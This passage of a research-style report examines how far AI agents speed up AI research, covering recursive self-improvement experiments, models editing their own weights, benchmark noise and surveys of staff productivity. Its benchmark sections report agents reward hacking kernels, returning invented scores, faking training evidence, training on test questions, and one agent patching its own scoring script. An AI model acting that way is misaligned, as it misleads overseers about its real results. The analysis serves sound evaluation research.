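Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. They work at Weco, the company behind a research agent called AIDE. Their system, AIDE², has an inner loop, in which a research agent works on ordinary tasks, and an outer loop, in which another agent rewrites the research agent. Each round goes like this:

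1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks in machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimization and harness design. It edits a program for each task and sees a public score after each attempt.
3. It stops when it has spent a fixed number of dollars on model calls and on running its programs, and submits one program per task.
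4. Hidden data determine the grade. The new version replaces the previous best only if its average grade is higher.

Because the budget is fixed, a version can't raise its grade just by using more resources. The hidden data also matter, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the public scores but not on the hidden ones.

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs produced two and four successive improvements.

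Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. The table gives the average scores with their standard errors. Version 47 was the best agent at the halfway point, and version 85 at the end.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
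| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 clearly improved on the starting agent, but it clearly beat the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench. Their results on MLE-Bench and FML-bench are too close to tell apart. The dramatic weather result comes from only three attempts at one task. Both evolved versions found the same highly effective set of changes on every attempt, while each of the other agents found a comparable solution at most once.

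The eight days of automated work built on the two years of human work rather than replacing them, because the human-built agent ran the outer loop and wrote all 99 rewrites, using Claude Opus 4.7. The starting agent was also a stripped-down version of AIDE with some obvious weaknesses. For instance, it put its entire history into each prompt, and some of its runs crashed when the prompt grew too long for the model. Version 85 uses short summaries instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more money for experiments. It also divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on the best program so far.

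A better harness can partly make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with version 85 and a budget of $20 per run, slightly more than the 1796 that the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the starting agent. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness.

The agents also became less prone to reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues had them write faster kernels, then put the kernels into complete training programs. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in full training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The gap between version 85 and the human-built agent was only about three of the 38 test cases. The measure can't distinguish a deliberate trick from a real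 optimization that didn't carry over to full training.

### Does the improved agent improve agents better?

The main AIDE² run produced agents that were better at research tasks, but none of these improved versions rewrote an agent. The run therefore didn't test how well they could do so, the ability that matters most for recursion.

Weco has published a four-level scale of recursive self-improvement, according to iCompaas. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post by a company that builds AI agents, describes two of the levels. Level 1, "Net Positive", requires a series of improvements that carry over to new tasks and hold up against a fair human baseline on a fixed budget. Level 2, "Ignition", requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements than what came before. Weco claims to have reached only Level 1 and says it does not believe the current system is near an intelligence explosion.

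Srikanth and colleagues tested for ignition by putting version 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 rounds and the human-built agent in charge for another three. All six runs started by rewriting the same agent, version 47. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The runs with version 47 in charge got close to their final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the others, but results varied so much between runs that three of each were too few to establish a difference. They call the test inconclusive and say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

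Even a clear result would not have shown whether version 47 is a better improver than the starting agent, because the test didn't include the starting agent. Version 47 may be much better than the starting agent and still only match the human-built one. The outer loop may also depend mainly on its language model, so that any reasonable harness would do about as well. Running the starting agent in the outer loop would help distinguish these explanations.

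### Models that edit their own weights

A harness can only make better use of the model inside it. In November 2026, several research groups let models change their own weights directly, without the usual training. The idea followed an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

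In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a small model edit its own weights. The model receives a list of its weight matrices, picks one or two, and proposes an edit, such as multiplying a block of weights by a constant. A separate program tests the edit on practice questions and keeps it if the model answers more of them correctly. The edited model then proposes the next edit.

In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH500. To measure typical performance, Ling and colleagues also chose some runs in advance, and these gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

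The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. When the list of matrices followed the order of the layers, 62% of its valid edits were in the first layer. It often reused numbers it had just read, and it justified one successful edit with the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from a practice answer.

Ling and colleagues ran two controls, both with the weaker of their two setups. In one, the original model proposed every edit to a separate copy that answered the questions. On average, this worked about as well as letting the edited model propose the next edit, so recursion gave no clear gain. In the other, a program chose edits at random. Its best GSM8K model scored 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for self-editing. On MATH500, random search found nothing with the same budget, while self-editing reached 17.3%. The model's choices helped on the harder problems,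 but testing many edits and keeping those that happened to work explains much of the success.

A larger model can make better-reasoned edits to its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model tools to run code on its weights, inspect its internal activity and compare its answers before and after an edit. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves so badly that they couldn't solve any problems.

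The best edit added 0.5 to one set of numbers in every layer of a certain type. After the change, fewer answers ran past the length limit before the model reached a conclusion, so the model may have become better at finishing its answers rather than at mathematics. Fan and colleagues present the rising accuracy over eight sessions as a first step towards recursive self-improvement. But every session started from the original weights, and no edited model made the next edit, so the experiment can't show whether the improvements build on one another.

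In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the edited model keep editing itself. In each of five generations, a 27-billion-parameter model wrote eight candidate edits, and the one that did best on 500 hidden problems became permanent if it beat the current model. The model answered each problem four times, and the successive generations gained 24, 10, 2, 14 and 0 correct answers out of 2,000.

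Those gains add up to 2.5 percentage points. On a separate set of 500 problems, the final model gained only 1.45 points, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Some of the difference may come from luck in picking the best of eight candidates. The experiment had no control in which the original model wrote all the edits, so the later gains don't show that the edited models had become better editors.

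### The cost of checking

Testing every proposed change uses many tokens. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures the number of tokens an agent spends on trying to improve itself, including failed attempts, while it works through a series of coding and computer tasks. The paper calls this number the "tax".

One study compared three elaborate methods with a simple one, in which the agent reviews its recent failures after every four tasks and updates a single page of notes, without testing whether the new notes help. Across two models and two sets of tasks, the simple method was at least as accurate as any of the elaborate ones.

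| Method | What it rewrites | Share of tax spent on checking | Share of tax spent on changes never used | Total tokens saved by using notes instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | The agent's control code | 74.8% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 78.1% | 37.9% | 71.0% |
| RRSI | The harness, with limits on overfitting | 93.6% | 23.7% | 68.2% |

On one set of 89 tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test skills it already had and 182 million to do the tasks. The Meta-Harness agent did the same tasks with 30 million fewer tokens than the agent with notes, but finding the improvements took 578 million. If the search for improvements stopped and the agent kept saving tokens at that rate, it would take about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as the search used.

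The comparison favours cheap methods in some ways. Each series had at most 89 tasks, so expensive improvements had little time to recover their cost. A company that uses an improved agent for millions of tasks could do so easily. The accuracy differences were also small. In the series above, the notes beat Meta-Harness by a single task. The study also didn't cover AI research, where a simple page of notes might be less useful.

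Still, the resources needed for checking limit how much a better improver can speed up the loop. If checking uses 75% of the resources, an agent that needed none to come up with ideas would reduce the total by only a quarter. At 94%, it would save 6%. To speed up the loop much more than that, the agent would have to propose fewer bad ideas or find a way to test ideas with fewer resources.

It may be possible to spend less time on testing. ELITE, a system from November 2026, combines promising changes by comparing their code instead of running every candidate on a set of tasks. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took about three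 times as long as ELITE.

### What stays fixed, and whether gains level off

These systems change only part of what determines their performance. AIDE² and both Gödel machines keep the same base model. The self-editing models change their weights, but only slightly. The best GSM8K and MATH500 models in the Self-WSP experiment differed from the original in at most 0.2% of their weights. Such edits can fix a specific weakness, such as a failure to stop, but they are a long way from training a more capable successor.

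In all of these experiments, people also choose the goal and set up the evaluator. A fixed evaluator can itself stall progress. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows once an agent has learned everything its test can distinguish. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators have proposed a method to avoid this slowdown.

Letting an agent change its evaluator creates a different problem, which AIDE² ran into by accident. One task's scoring script wrongly failed a program on every test case if the program crashed on any one of them, and version 85 included a patch that fixed this. The repair was legitimate, but part of the rise in the grade may reflect better scoring rather than better research. The results on the four outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

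The available evidence suggests that gains level off. In the Self-WSP experiment, a few lucky runs kept improving, but typical ones made little further progress. Zhang and Li's model gained 34 correct answers in its first two generations and 16 in the next three. In the ignition test, average grades flattened near 0.78, about where the main AIDE² run had ended. However, gains could also have leveled off because the agents were close to the highest score the test allows.

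The time between improvements avoids some of this ambiguity. In the main AIDE² run, the seven improvements took 2, 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 rounds to find, and the last 14 rounds produced none. Because the same agent proposed all the changes and every version had the same budget for its tasks, this suggests that improvements were getting harder to find, as β in the growth equation describes. However, seven gains of different sizes give only a rough picture.

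## When a benchmark gain is not a research gain

The benchmarks, the speedrun and the experiments with self-rewriting agents all measure progress by a score. A higher score means faster research only if the gain is more than luck and the agent achieved it without cheating. The result also has to be usable, keep working in much larger models, and speed up a part of the work that was holding research back. Any of these conditions can fail, but other flaws in benchmarks make AI systems look less capable than they are.

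### Picking the luckiest result

Suppose an agent writes 650 versions of a training program, about as many as GPT-5.5 wrote in METR's speedrun experiment. All the versions are equally good, taking 80 seconds on average, but runs of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The agent runs every version once and keeps the fastest.

TraderMath's *How Many Trials Stand Behind a Result* gives the expected best of a set of purely random results as about 1.5 standard deviations better than average for 10 results, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. For 650 it is about 3.1, so the winner should finish in about 79.1 seconds, an apparent gain of 1.2%. A single program run once would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing this well by luck, so anyone who sees only the winner will find the gain convincing.

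Running the winner again eliminates the false gain, because the new runs don't share the original run's luck. Forty new runs will average about 80 seconds, with a standard error of about 0.05 seconds. The average has to exclude the original run, since averaging it with one new run would still show half of the false gain. When METR re-ran the apparent speedrun gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in this way, they disappeared.

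In a real search some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this with normally distributed effects and errors. If the errors are independent, then on average:

real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the versions' true speeds and e is the standard deviation of the noise. If s is 0.1 seconds and e is 0.3, the real share is 10%. The winner measures about one second faster than the average version but is only 0.1 seconds faster. Keeping it is still the right choice, but the reported gain is ten times too large.

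Hu and Tang also measured the effect in small language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, scores them on a fixed set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In four runs that started from a good instruction and used 16 questions, the model appeared to gain an average of 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and didn't change on the second.

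Testing on a small set of unused questions corrects most of this bias. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 such questions removed the average bias and took a tenth as many evaluations as the search, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Luck matters much less for large gains than for a 1% speedrun gain. The agents in *Athanor* re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and 19 had scored higher the first time than their average in later evaluations. But the difference averaged only 0.4 points, while the project raised the score by about 50.

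False wins also waste experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 agent runs from three benchmarks. On the NanoGPT speedrun, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements really beat the best so far in that run. On Chip-Bench, where agents optimize hardware designs, the figure was 29%, no better than the 31% for results on which the agents gave no verdict. On the speedrun, 60% of follow-up experiments built on a false win. Agents that handled noise better could therefore make faster progress with the same computing power, even without better ideas.

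A program can also score well because an agent happened to implement its idea well. Benchmarks score the program, but other researchers often want the idea behind it. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selected programs with new programs based on the same ideas, across 31 tasks with tabular data. The selected programs scored only about 0.4 points higher, and in one analysis, leaving out a single task almost eliminated the difference.

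### Cheating and leaked test questions

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tested how often agents make real improvements to published research, and how often they fake them. Each of the 48 tasks gives an agent a paper, its code and data, a published result to beat, and one H100 chip. The study used two models from 2025 and two harnesses, Modular and ARG. Modular is a standard design. Moukpe and colleagues built ARG, which explores several solutions in parallel, backtracks and analyses failures. Each combination of model and harness had either four 6-hour runs or two 12-hour runs per task.

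| Model and harness | Success, 6 hours | Success, 12 hours | Gaming, 6 hours | Gaming, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |

Gaming here means reward hacking, such as returning an invented score or faking evidence of training. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the Modular harness and 12 hours, and the checks flagged more than twice as many runs for gaming as there were runs that improved on the published result. The checks flagged no runs with ARG, but Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which part of the harness made the difference. They also didn't measure how often the checks, which rely partly on language models, miss cheating or flag legitimate work.

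A success on DeltaML-Bench, even one achieved without cheating, may not be an algorithmic improvement. Any result above the published figure counts, so a lucky run of nearly unchanged code can succeed. The score also doesn't account for how much computation the new solution uses. The gains were concentrated in a few tasks. In each of the eight combinations of model, harness and time limit, the five best tasks accounted for between 58% and 98% of the total improvement. In six of the eight, the median task showed no improvement.

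Contamination, a different problem, occurs when test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. This can happen during the research itself. In PostTrainBench, one of the benchmarks Shi and colleagues examined, an agent has ten hours on one chip to train a small model for a particular test. The benchmark's auditors found that agents had trained on test questions or used a forbidden model in 11 of 90 runs. Eight of these were among the 14 runs on BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, and none were among the 15 runs on a mathematics contest.

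Shi and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 usually broke the rules by testing the model they were training, reading which questions it had failed, writing training examples to cover those questions and testing it again. The GPT models broke the rules less often, and when they did, they mostly repeated one recipe with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result.

Contamination can also occur before the benchmark run, if the agent's training data included the answers. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and poor test design had made SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, unreliable for measuring progress in the best models.

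### Work that passes the tests but isn't good enough to use

A solution can pass a benchmark's tests without cheating and still be of little use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

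Maintainers approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was badly written. Bad style matters much less in an experiment that a researcher will delete a week later than in a program that many people maintain, such as a company's main training code. The loss in research may therefore be smaller than METR's figure.

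For acceleration, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing changes, the number of useful changes would still double whenever the number of passing ones did. METR found that maintainer approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore can't establish whether usefulness is falling further behind.

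### Gains that depend on model size

Agents mostly experiment on small models because large ones cost too much. This works well for improvements that help equally at every size, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes help more in larger runs. In their small experiments, all the changes they tested produced a combined gain of less than 10x. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models, the known changes produce a gain of about 3,360x. This is the product of 352x from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7x from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6x from everything else.

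An agent that relies on a small benchmark can therefore select the wrong idea. Suppose idea A saves 20% of the compute at every size. Idea B needs 10% more compute than the old method in a small run, but its efficiency relative to that method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the agent tests both on a small model, it will keep A and reject B. In a run with 10,000 times the compute, A is still 1.25 times as efficient as the old method, while B is about 14.5 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones.

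A gain can also shrink when the model is larger. Brunborg's table of word sequences, for example, might help a large model much less than a small one, because a large model learns many more of the sequences itself.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is proportional to the smaller of two quantities, algorithm quality (A) and training compute (T). If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising A to 20 adds nothing more until T also grows. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to benefit from.

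Small experiments are still useful for more ordinary improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues removed a group of post-2017 changes from a modern transformer, the efficiency loss was about the same at every size they tested. Karpathy's 20 changes and the speedrun's Muon optimizer also carried over to larger models.

Because efficiency gains depend on size, measured progress can also be rapid when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a company uses the same transformer design every year but trains it with more compute. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows each year, because transformers gain more from size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that such a series of models can improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM and by 0% relative to a standard transformer.

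### The parts of research that benchmarks supply

A benchmark gives an agent a problem that someone thinks is worth solving, a measure of success, and usually a fast way to check the result. Researchers often have to come up with all three themselves.

The choice of measure can change a study's results. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses to test. The agents' results varied substantially, partly because they chose different measures, such as trading volume in dollars or in shares. A benchmark avoids this disagreement by fixing the measure in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models became less efficient when they couldn't see the scoring rule. That result is statistically uncertain, but it also suggests that models' benchmark performance depends partly on being given the measure.

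Agents also benefit from fast checking on the speedrun, where they can find out in about two minutes whether a change helped. In the Athanor project, a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation another 26 minutes. A training run for a leading model takes weeks or months. As with Google's kernel, speeding up the part of research that can be checked quickly can't save more time than that part takes.

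### How benchmarks understate progress

Tests with short time limits understate what agents can do with more resources. PostTrainBench allows ten chip-hours, while Athanor's four agents had about 3,300, using 32 chips for 104 hours. They trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B, and raised its average on held-out tests from 9.2 to 48.2. The Qwen developers' official instruction-following version scored 47.9, and the version they trained to reason at length scored 63.0. The agents' best score on the development tests was about 50 after $1,100 of spending and 66 after $10,300, so a short test would have missed much of the gain. The agents combined known methods and used public training data, much of it generated by stronger models.

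Some agents also stop too soon. The median Chip-Bench run used only 19% of its allotted time, and on every task the best run lasted longer than the worst. A low score may therefore mean that an agent stopped early, which a different prompt or harness might fix.

The harness alone can make a large difference to a model's score. On DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5's success rate was more than three times as high with ARG as with the Modular harness at both time limits, so anyone who tested it only with Modular would have badly underestimated it. ARG helped Claude Sonnet 4 much less, and in the longer runs Claude did slightly worse with it, so the best harness depends on the model.

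Most benchmarks also test agents without a human partner. In METR's study of code changes, the models had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human programmer would normally fix a change that was rejected over style and resubmit it, and an agent might be able to do the same. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a basic limit on what the models can do.

Faulty tests also lower scores, so a large advance by a model near the highest possible score can raise its score only a little. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular fix can reject other valid solutions, and Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If 7% were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 93%. A model that improved from 80% to 90% would then have cut its failures on the sound tasks from 13% of the benchmark to 3%, a more than fourfold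 reduction, while its score rose by only an eighth.

Models improve faster than researchers publish. DeltaML-Bench came out in August 2026 but tested only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On TasteVal, the best models' efficiency with experiments has recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, a result for a model one year behind the best would understate the best models' efficiency by a factor of about 16.

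These errors don't simply cancel those that inflate scores, because their sizes vary between benchmarks and between models. To estimate the speed of progress, researchers need to know whether the errors change over time. A harness that lowers every model's score by the same proportion doesn't change the measured growth rate, but if newer models cheat more, or benefit more from long runs, the trend will be wrong.

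### What a convincing benchmark would need

A gain would be much stronger evidence of faster research if the benchmark had these features:

1. It measures noise before it credits a gain. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged baseline with several random seeds. It then repeats its best candidates with new seeds and accepts a gain only if it is at least twice the normal variation.
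2. It uses one score to guide the search and another to judge the result. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes that the final test should never feed back into the search. Athanor's agents didn't know that their held-out tests existed, and Srikanth and colleagues kept four outside benchmarks out of the selection of AIDE² agents.
3. It fixes the budget for the search, including failed attempts, and the compute that the finished method may use. The budget is large enough for agents to keep improving after the first day.
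4. It tests the finished method on new problems and at several model sizes, including sizes larger than any the agent used.
5. It gives experts the same problem and budget, with AI assistance for some of them and without it for others.
6. It leaves some of the choice of problem and measure to the agent, and checks later whether other researchers use the result.

Athanor has most of the first two features, but it used only one model size and had no human team for comparison. Evidence about acceleration would also require repeating the benchmark with successive AI models, several times each because the results are noisy. The Athanor project cost about $11,800, so five repetitions with each of three successive models would cost about $177,000, not including pay for experts.

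## Surveys of researchers and of AI company staff

Benchmarks leave out much of what happens in a real laboratory, from choosing a problem to waiting for chips. Surveys can cover this work because the people who do it answer them. They are also cheap, and an AI company can run one about a model it hasn't released. Some surveys collect people's estimates of how much AI helps them now, while others collect expert forecasts of how much it will speed up AI progress. Neither kind involves observing research directly. People estimating how much AI helps them have to imagine how the same work would have gone without it.

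### How much staff think AI helps

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x, and Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. One reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, is METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

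In an earlier survey, from 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Going from 1.5x to 4x would be a large increase, but the two surveys had different samples and wording.

Newer figures are scarce. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentioned internal productivity estimates but withheld most of them for competitive reasons. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that many staff had the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It gave detailed data on how researchers use agents, but no survey results.

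The most detailed public survey covers people outside the big AI companies. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Gains in speed and value can differ a lot because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher without AI might spend a 40-hour week on two experiments. With AI, the experiments take 32 hours, and the researcher spends the other 8 on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 48 hours without it. The week's work would have taken 88 hours without AI, so the researcher is 2.2 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the two experiments together, the value of the week's work has risen by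 10%.

Anthropic's question was about projects that people would have worked on anyway, so answers should exclude the dashboard. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still count such extra work.

The range of 1.4x to 2x comes from three versions of the value question. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer half to the third, but the answers to these two questions didn't match well, so the wording alone can change the result considerably.

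METR examined seven people who gave at least two answers of 10x or more. It could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about METR's earlier research, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not represent technical workers.

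As a further check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary, which suggests that respondents find the tools valuable. But the employer gets most of the benefit of extra output, and METR had Claude estimate the salaries, so this is weak support for any particular multiplier.

The survey also asked one of the value questions for three dates. The median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents thus thought that AI's contribution had grown by about half in a year and would grow by another quarter in the next. The growth models need figures like these, but this trend is unreliable because the 2025 value was recalled a year later and the 2027 value is a guess.

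### Timing developers instead of asking them

METR's doubts about self-reports go back to a randomized trial from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on randomly chosen tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

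The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. The developers' mistaken beliefs are still relevant, since METR knows of no other study that ran both a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure. In the wider literature, surveys report larger gains than experiments do. But most of the experiments are older than the surveys and tested weaker models, so part of that gap may reflect real progress.

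In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Tasks took 4% less time with AI among the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

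METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, probably partly because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

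A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Imagine ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to 2 hours and the other six to 9 hours, saving 38% of the time. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Agents also made time harder to record, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much.

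Estimates based on records of people's work with AI do not rely on memory, but they are still affected by which tasks are recorded. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x for seven METR staff in January 2026. The figures cover only tasks the staff did with Claude Code, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true uplift.

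Impressions of single achievements can be misleading too. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, several people said it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

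### What a true fourfold uplift would imply

Even an accurate figure for one person's output wouldn't give the pace of a whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety research organisation, lists several things that "4x" could mean:

- The company would do equally well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
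- It would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar staff.
- Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI.
- AI does three-quarters of the work.

Redwood Research uses the first meaning, which is the most demanding because four times as many people would achieve less than the same people working four times as fast, and because last week's work may include tasks that weren't worth doing without AI.

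To turn uplift into the pace of AI progress, Redwood Research assumes that about two-thirds of progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With the same number of chips, its estimate amounts to:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × L^w + 1/3

Redwood Research gives labour, as opposed to experiment compute, a weight of 0.55 in research, so an uplift of 4x speeds up research about 2.15 times and AI progress about 1.75 times. That would be close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as "dramatic acceleration".

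Anthropic's estimate was much lower. It put the effect of the reported 4x uplift on overall progress below 2x, and said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, roughly 40x. In Redwood Research's formula, this corresponds to a labour weight of about 0.25. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this weight.

| Weight of labour (w) | Pace of progress with 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
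|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic's 40x) | 1.3x | about 40x |
| 0.3 (Redwood's low value) | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 (Redwood's best guess) | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 (Redwood's high value) | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The formula also sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at exactly 1. With σ at 0.5, as in the earlier example with a fixed supply of chips, no amount of extra labour can double the pace of research, so overall AI progress would never be more than about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its estimate, and Redwood Research asked it to publish the calculation or let outsiders review the model privately.

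Redwood Research thinks a true 4x is very unlikely. Its own guess, which it calls imprecise, is about 1.55x, which its formula converts to 18% faster progress. If it believed the 4x, it would cut its median estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI research from five years to two and a half. Most of that change would come from learning that AI is already more capable than it had thought, and only a little from the faster progress itself.

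Low figures for the whole company and high figures for individuals can both be right. Commenters on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* noted that in February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up at 15% to 20%. In the survey for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, 16 staff estimated their uplift at between 1.3x and 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of about 2.5x. If labour had a weight of 0.3, a true 2x uplift would speed up progress by 15%.

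METR also suspects that staff overestimated the uplift from Mythos Preview, according to a statement in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. To improve the surveys, METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity for a living, about the value their colleagues produce. Redwood Research would rather ask employees who have thought hard about what uplift means, even if they aren't a representative sample.

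### Asking whether AI could replace a researcher

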